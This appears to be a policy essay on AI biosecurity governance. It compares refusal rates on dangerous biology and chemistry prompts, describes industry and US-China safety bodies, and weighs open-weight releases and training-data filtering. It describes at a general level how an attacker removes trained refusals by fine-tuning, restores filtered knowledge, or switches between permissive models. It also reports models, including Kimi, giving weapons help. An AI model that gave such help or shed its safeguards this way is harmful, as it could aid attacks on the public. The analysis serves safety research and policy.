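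Newer projects involve many of the same companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They are modelling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). In October 2026 the British government launched a laboratory for biological risks linked to AI, with about €115 million of public money. Its backers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the biology company Basecamp Research, according to 24matins' *OpenAI, Anthropic et DeepMind rejoignent l'effort britannique pour la biosécurité* (2026).

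### The Shanghai framework

China's nearest equivalent to an industry body for sharing biosafety practice is a published method, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Any developer can use it, and DeepSeek took its red lines from version 2.0.

The framework sets two lines for a model's risk. The red line marks an intolerable outcome, and the yellow line gives early warning of it. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control how it deploys the model. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

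In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first version of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework to 18 models from seven Chinese and Western developers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) reports that none had crossed a red line, but in biology and chemistry the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed a yellow line. Every model beat human experts on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, and two beat them at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

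The researchers also measured how often the models refused a set of explicitly dangerous questions and a set of more elaborate scenarios in each field. The table gives the refusal rates for some of the models.

| Model | Developer | Biology, explicit | Biology, elaborate | Chemistry, explicit | Chemistry, elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 93.6% | 87.7% | 21.8% | 83.2% |
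| o4-mini | OpenAI | 100% | 74.8% | 45.4% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 100% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 42.1% | 64.6% | 4.2% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 84.5% | 50.4% | 18.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 59.6% | 33.2% | 1.3% | 53.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral | 66.3% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek | 54.9% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 47.6% |

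The ranking on the elaborate biology prompts resembles the one SecureBio found a year later, with Claude at the top and Mistral and a DeepSeek V3 model near the bottom. The results on the explicit questions match that ranking less well. Google's model refused fewer of the explicit biology questions than either DeepSeek model did, and Claude refused only about a fifth of the explicit chemistry questions. Oddly, models refused explicit chemical requests less often than elaborate ones. Many of the supposedly explicit questions may look like ordinary chemistry, in which case the low scores exaggerate the problem.

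The laboratory also specified how often a model should refuse, which neither the Seoul commitments nor those of China's AI Industry Alliance did. Its suggested yellow line for hazardous biological knowledge assumes that a model refuses at least 80% of the prompts in each of the two biology sets. Only Anthropic's two models reached that rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it only with its reasoning mode on.

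The line is less strict than that because it averages four scores, two for refusing and two for not knowing hazardous biology. A model's lack of knowledge can therefore offset its willingness to help. Applying the formula to the published results puts only Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B on the safe side. The Llama model is small and had the lowest score on the hazardous knowledge test. A developer could thus get a model back on the safe side by removing biology from its training data, without teaching it to refuse anything. The laboratory calls its thresholds a preliminary reference and says that setting them properly would take a more detailed study of the threats.

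The Shanghai report is some of the best evidence that safety practice passes between the two countries. Its researchers drew on the FMF's 2024 work to describe the stages of a biological attack, and they ran their biology and chemistry tests on free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. They borrowed only public material and had no access to more hazardous private test sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's exam in practical virology. They relied instead on public benchmarks, which they admit are a poor substitute for real situations.

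Concordia AI also runs a public risk monitor, which tracks models from Chinese and Western developers over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early summary of its findings, reported that the highest biological risk index had risen by 38% in a year and the highest chemical one by 17%. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Claude stayed low. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. By August, after launching a new version of the monitor, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both reports could be true, since a model that refuses more often may still be more dangerous if it knows much more. The new version may also measure risk differently.

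The monitor names model families, whereas CAICT mostly publishes anonymous results. A Chinese developer with weak safeguards and its customers can therefore use the monitor to see how the developer compares with its rivals.

### Forums open to both sides

Some international bodies could include both Chinese and Western experts, but they mostly work on policy or biology, not on what chatbots refuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, proposed an international forum in its 2023 report *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. NTI has since convened the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together scientists, AI developers and policy experts. The forum has mainly produced expert statements and policy proposals.

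The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which grew out of NTI's work and opened in Geneva in 2024, offers free software called the Common Mechanism. It helps companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested a dangerous sequence. Chinese suppliers can use it as easily as American ones. The software may stop someone who has already received help from a chatbot, though it doesn't make any model refuse.

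China and the United States both belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. China has led a workshop there on AI and chemical safety. Concordia AI thinks this may be why a white paper from China's central government discussed the risks of AI for dual-use chemicals but not for biological or nuclear weapons. Other Chinese government bodies have mentioned the biological and nuclear risks, so the omission probably does not mean that Beijing dismisses them.

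### The Paris Call and the US-China talks

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two governments with the most power over leading AI developers.

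The US and Chinese governments have held talks on AI, though the first achieved little. When officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes a two-year freeze in the talks, which ended when President Trump visited China in May 2026 and agreed with President Xi to start a regular dialogue.

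ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that at a summit in Washington that September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the summit also said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

The November plans were closer to the kind of work the FMF does. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models at a meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A fuller copy of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that this would include testing before release. It also says Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails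 because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

On 17 November, the day before the regional summit in Shenzhen, it was still unclear who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear whether Mindgard's discovery that Kimi would give bioweapons advice would count as a serious incident. By then the two countries had agreed on the channel and a plan to compare tests, but had made no known commitment on weapons help.

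### Who is in the room

The FMF has good reasons to keep some of its material private. A list of questions that models should refuse also shows attackers what they might ask, which is why SecureBio does not name the theme on which nearly every model failed. Attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks until every affected company had fixed its models.

Competition law is another reason, because rivals that agree on which requests to refuse could look like a cartel. The FMF worked with its members' lawyers for about a year to define what they could share (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It still calls for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Admitting a company that answers to another government would make the legal questions harder.

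Lack of trust may be the biggest obstacle to sharing with Chinese developers. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the FMF to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that trained models on their models' answers. The three are unlikely to reveal their own weak points to companies they accuse of copying them. Privacy also makes members more candid, since a company may tell a few rivals about a problem that it would never publish.

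But the membership leaves out many of the developers that most need help. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and Meta all had leading models that refused fewer than 30% of SecureBio's dangerous prompts, and only Meta is a member. All four publish their weights, so stricter refusals elsewhere do not stop anyone from using these models.

Exclusion from these bodies does not explain all of the weakness in refusals. DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 refused almost none of RefusalBench's openly harmful prompts, which developers can fix without confidential datasets. Shared material would help more with technical questions, because a developer without specialists may not realise which ones are dangerous.

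Secrecy is also harder to justify for this kind of knowledge than for jailbreaks. An outside tester can tell a developer which topics its model handles badly without sharing the questions or revealing anything about a competitor's defences. SecureBio has already run its private prompts on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral, so it could send each company a confidential summary. Concordia could do the same from Beijing, where political distrust would be less of a problem. The companies would still have to act on what they received. DeepSeek promises in its policy to accept reports of problems, but Moonshot left Mindgard's warning unanswered for more than a month.

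## Open-weight releases and the argument from what is already available

When outsiders show that a hosted model gives weapons help, its developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the fix. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Thinking Machines writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release, because users can train it away. Thinking Machines, an American company, publishes weights itself, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

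Trained refusals are still useful, because most people use a model as they find it, often through a hosting company, and a would-be attacker may lack the skill to retrain one. But if a developer publishes the weights, a determined attacker could retrain even a model that refuses every weapons question. A developer that releases weights and shares the norm of refusing weapons help therefore has to do more than train refusals.

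### Restraint before release

A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model can give less help. It can also test the model with its refusals removed, and keep the weights private if the results are worrying.

Thinking Machines ran that kind of test on its Inkling models. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. The altered versions offered no new help in either area and performed about as well as existing open-weight models. This test is more realistic than measuring a refusal rate, because it shows what an attacker would have after altering the model. It is also stricter than DeepSeek's promise to test without its usual filters, because removing the filters alone would leave the trained refusals in place.

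Keeping the weights private is the surest option, but it gives up the benefits of openness. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of a large model, Muse Spark Open, and said the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of its internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Companies also keep their best models private to make money from them, so withholding weights is good evidence of the norm only when the company explains what danger it found.

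### Whether data filtering works

Filtering training data is harder to undo than refusal training, which a few hundred steps of further training can be enough to reverse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about dual-use biology before training a model. The model's general abilities did not suffer, and its knowledge of dangerous biology stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it.

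However, 10,000 steps on a small model are cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. That assumes the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to use it, which may be the harder part.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, and barely affected other tasks. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved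 only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

Further training on the withheld data restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. They tested only one type of model and trained each version once. They measured performance on viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

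The models in that study did not use their data on other viruses to infer what they had missed about one family. It is less clear whether large chatbots would be so limited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data and whether filtering must become more extensive as models become more capable. Thinking Machines suspects that filtering could work in biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents. It concedes that a model with strong general reasoning might derive these findings anyway.

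A newer approach combines filtering with training that suppresses a subject. *DETER* (November 2026) reports that the combination preserved general ability better than suppression alone. Its experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, and models of up to about a billion parameters, so they do not establish that the method would work on weapons knowledge in a large model.

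Filtering training data therefore seems to be a better safeguard than refusals for an open-weight model, but it will not stop a skilled attacker who has the data that was removed. Developers could still adopt it immediately for the narrowest and most dangerous topics, as SecureBio recommends.

### How Reflection AI tested Beam

Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that cannot or will not use Chinese models. Beam has 501 billion parameters, more than 150 times as many as the largest model in the protein study.

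Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes biological testing in unusual detail. The company compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. The table shows results on four knowledge tests, with a reference score based on human specialists' performance.

| Test | Human experts | Beam | Best of the 13 models | Beam's rank |
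|---|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8th |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% | joint 3rd |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 1st |

Beam also came eleventh in both of two longer tasks in which models worked with DNA sequences using software tools.

In Reflection's tests on SecureBio's BioTIER prompts, Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Only Meta's Muse Glimmer refused more of the dangerous prompts. Most open-weight models refused far fewer, and ten of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer. These figures are not comparable with SecureBio's own, because Reflection used different models as graders. For example, Reflection scored OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B at 61.3%, while SecureBio scored it at 47.1%.

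Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Half used Beam and half used Moonshot's Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus. Nobody did any laboratory work. A specialist scored the plans, and nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users got zero. The averages were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but a single Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for most of the difference.

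Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but acknowledged that the trial was too small for statistical significance. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it can compare the two models but cannot measure how much either one helps. The average may also be the wrong figure to look at, because a model that helps one novice in ten a great deal could be more dangerous than one that helps everybody slightly. A trial with ten people per model could easily miss such an effect.

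Reflection's biological assessment does not describe any test of Beam with its refusals removed. This matters little for the knowledge tests, where models rarely refuse, but it matters more for the trial. Refusals may have held back the participants who used Beam, and an attacker who downloads the weights could remove those refusals. The company filtered its training data for personal information, sexual content and hacking material, but left filtering for other specific harms to future models.

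Reflection judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Its test results mostly support that. But the claim only compares Beam with other models, and doesn't show whether the baseline itself is safe.

### Why Apertus left out biological weapons

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of smaller open models, the larger with 70 billion parameters, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes safety tests that assume a moderately sophisticated attacker trying to make a weapon at home. The tests exclude biological weapons because making and maintaining them requires specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the components are so hard to obtain. Xu, Turki and colleagues consider tests for these weapons important for frontier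 models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized one.

For the weapons it did cover, the team tested copies with the refusals removed. None gave instructions that were sufficient on their own or added to what is on the web. The team also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against such weapons. The laboratory's evaluation may have covered biology.

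Equipment is a real obstacle, and Apertus is probably too weak to help much with a biological weapon. But the equipment argument applies only to an attacker working at home. Someone with access to a laboratory already has the equipment, and may lack the knowledge that a model could supply. Anthropic said in 2025 that it worries about biology partly because laboratory supplies have become cheaper and more standardised. The model's size is a better reason for the exclusion than the equipment, but it will not hold for long if the team keeps building stronger models.

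### Small steps from a moving baseline

Reflection's argument about Beam is sound for a single release. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one prevents almost no harm, while the developer loses its customers and researchers lose a useful tool.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 on some measure of help with a weapon, and developers treat any increase of up to 5% as immaterial. The figures in this table are invented.

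| Release | Best earlier open model | New model | Increase | Below a fixed limit of 150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 105 | 5% | Yes |
| 5th | 122 | 128 | 5% | Yes |
| 8th | 141 | 148 | 5% | Yes |
| 9th | 148 | 155 | 5% | No |
| 10th | 155 | 163 | 5% | No |

Each of the ten developers can truthfully say that its own release added almost nothing. But after all ten releases, the best open-weight model gives 63% more help than the best one did at the start, and nobody decided that this increase was acceptable.

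Something similar may already be happening on a small scale. Thinking Machines released Inkling after judging that it added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Reflection then included Inkling among the models it used to judge Beam. On the test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, Beam beat the previous best model by 0.3 percentage points. The difference is far too small to matter and may be chance, but the next developer can now compare its model with a slightly higher score.

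A fixed red line would stop the series in the table at the ninth release, whatever other developers had published. DeepSeek's policy applies such a check to its upper tiers, which cover every model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight one. The check is most useful there, because a model in the lowest tier is by definition weaker than something already available and so cannot raise the baseline.

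The lowest tier does leave a gap, however. The policy would stop DeepSeek from being the first to exceed the limit, but not from doing so after another developer had. If another developer released a model that scored 155, DeepSeek could release one that scored 154 without any red-line analysis, even though both were over the limit.

DeepSeek could reply that its restraint would achieve little by then. That is mostly true, but a second model can still make misuse easier if it is cheaper to run or simpler to adapt. Thinking Machines considered this for Inkling and wrote that staying within the existing range of dangerous capabilities was "important but not sufficient". Reflection advertises Beam as needing a third to a quarter of the computing power of many comparable models. That probably makes little difference to someone asking a few questions, but it could matter for an attacker running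 many automated attempts.

CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes a tiered approach in which developers decide how openly to release a model based on demonstrated safety instead of "ideology or precedent". The baseline argument relies on precedent, since it justifies a release by pointing to earlier ones.

### Asking one model after another

The same problem affects refusals. Marshall and colleagues used their BioTIER results to calculate how many of 398 dangerous prompts a person could get answered by switching between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379. Adding a second permissive model raised the total to 384, and six models together answered 388. All 52 models refused the remaining ten.

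An attacker gains little from combining models, since one permissive model already answers almost everything. By contrast, four leading closed models that SecureBio retested in July together answered only about 60% of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. If these had been the only models available, their refusals would have made a considerable difference.

Once one AI model supplies a piece of information, another model's refusal no longer protects anyone from it. The use of nuclear weapons is different, because if one state used them, each other state's restraint would still spare the people its own weapons would have killed. The control of nuclear exports is a closer parallel, since one willing supplier can undo the caution of all the others.

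Strict refusals still have some value because some models are more capable than others. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an old model and probably got many of its answers wrong. When a much more capable model refuses, it withholds help that the permissive model cannot provide. Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a closed model's refusals keep its most advanced help out of reach for a few months, until an open model catches up. Defenders can use that time, but only if they know what to prepare for.

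### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights generally accept that people can misuse them, but argue that the benefits are large and the demonstrated harm is small. Xu and colleagues present Apertus as public infrastructure that lets people avoid depending on a few providers. Reflection argues that researchers can make a model safer when they can inspect it and find its weaknesses.

Safety research supports that argument well. Thinking Machines points out that researchers needed direct access to open weights to learn how shallow trained refusals are. Defenders can also adapt an open model to their needs. The winning team in a US government competition on AI and cybersecurity trained a model to find and repair software flaws, and OpenAI turned its gpt-oss models into classifiers that check content against a written policy.

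Most of these examples come from computing, where a defender can often fix a flaw within days of finding it. Vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop, so giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time may favour the attacker more in biology than in software.

Developers can provide some of the benefits of open weights without publishing them. Thinking Machines suggests starting with monitored access for a limited group, then letting customers retrain a model that stays on the company's servers. The company could still watch for misuse and withdraw access. It would publish the weights only if the evidence from each stage supported going further, though it has not yet specified what evidence it would require.

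How much caution is reasonable depends largely on whether knowledge or practical skill is the main obstacle to making a weapon. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference score on the pathogen test, so open-weight models already have a good deal of the relevant knowledge. Yet the randomised laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 found no significant overall benefit for novices, and 17 of the 20 people in Reflection's trial scored zero. If attackers mainly lack practical skill, a slightly more knowledgeable model adds little danger. But the laboratory trial used models that are more than a year old, and Reflection's trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.
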